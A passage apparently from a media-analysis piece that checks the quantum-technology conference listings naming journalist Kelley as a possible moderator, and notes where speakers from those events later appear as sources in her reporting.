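Kelley was probably due to moderate, since organisers often ask a journalist to question a panel of officials and scientists, and each panel already had four speakers. For the federal security panel, for example, Alpha Events listed people from the State Department, Homeland Security, the Energy Department and a South Carolina quantum association. But that programme lists no moderator for either panel and does not mention Kelley, while her own listing does not describe her role. She may have joined after the organisers published one version, or dropped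 out before they published another. Neither version can show whether she attended or what she said.

The evidence is better for an event that her employer held the same year. Nextgov/FCW's *Quantum Summit* names her as a moderator, along with DiMolfetta and Chris Teale of Route Fifty. GovExec's *What federal leaders need to know about the quantum shift* describes what two of the speakers said there, which confirms that the event took place. The agenda on the Nextgov/FCW site covers encryption, government networks, quantum chips and military communications, but doesn't list who moderated each session.

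Some of the speakers at these events later appeared in her reporting. Garfield Jones was at CISA when he was listed as a speaker at the 2025 summit. By June 2026 he was an executive at QuSecure, which sells post-quantum security, and Kelley quoted his warning that agencies without an inventory of their encryption were "already behind". She gives his new job but doesn't mention his previous role at CISA, which would have helped readers weigh his expertise and commercial interest. Matt Cimaglia, an investor on the Quantum.Tech programme, is quoted in her joint story on the quantum orders. Washington's quantum community is small, so she could easily have met both men elsewhere.
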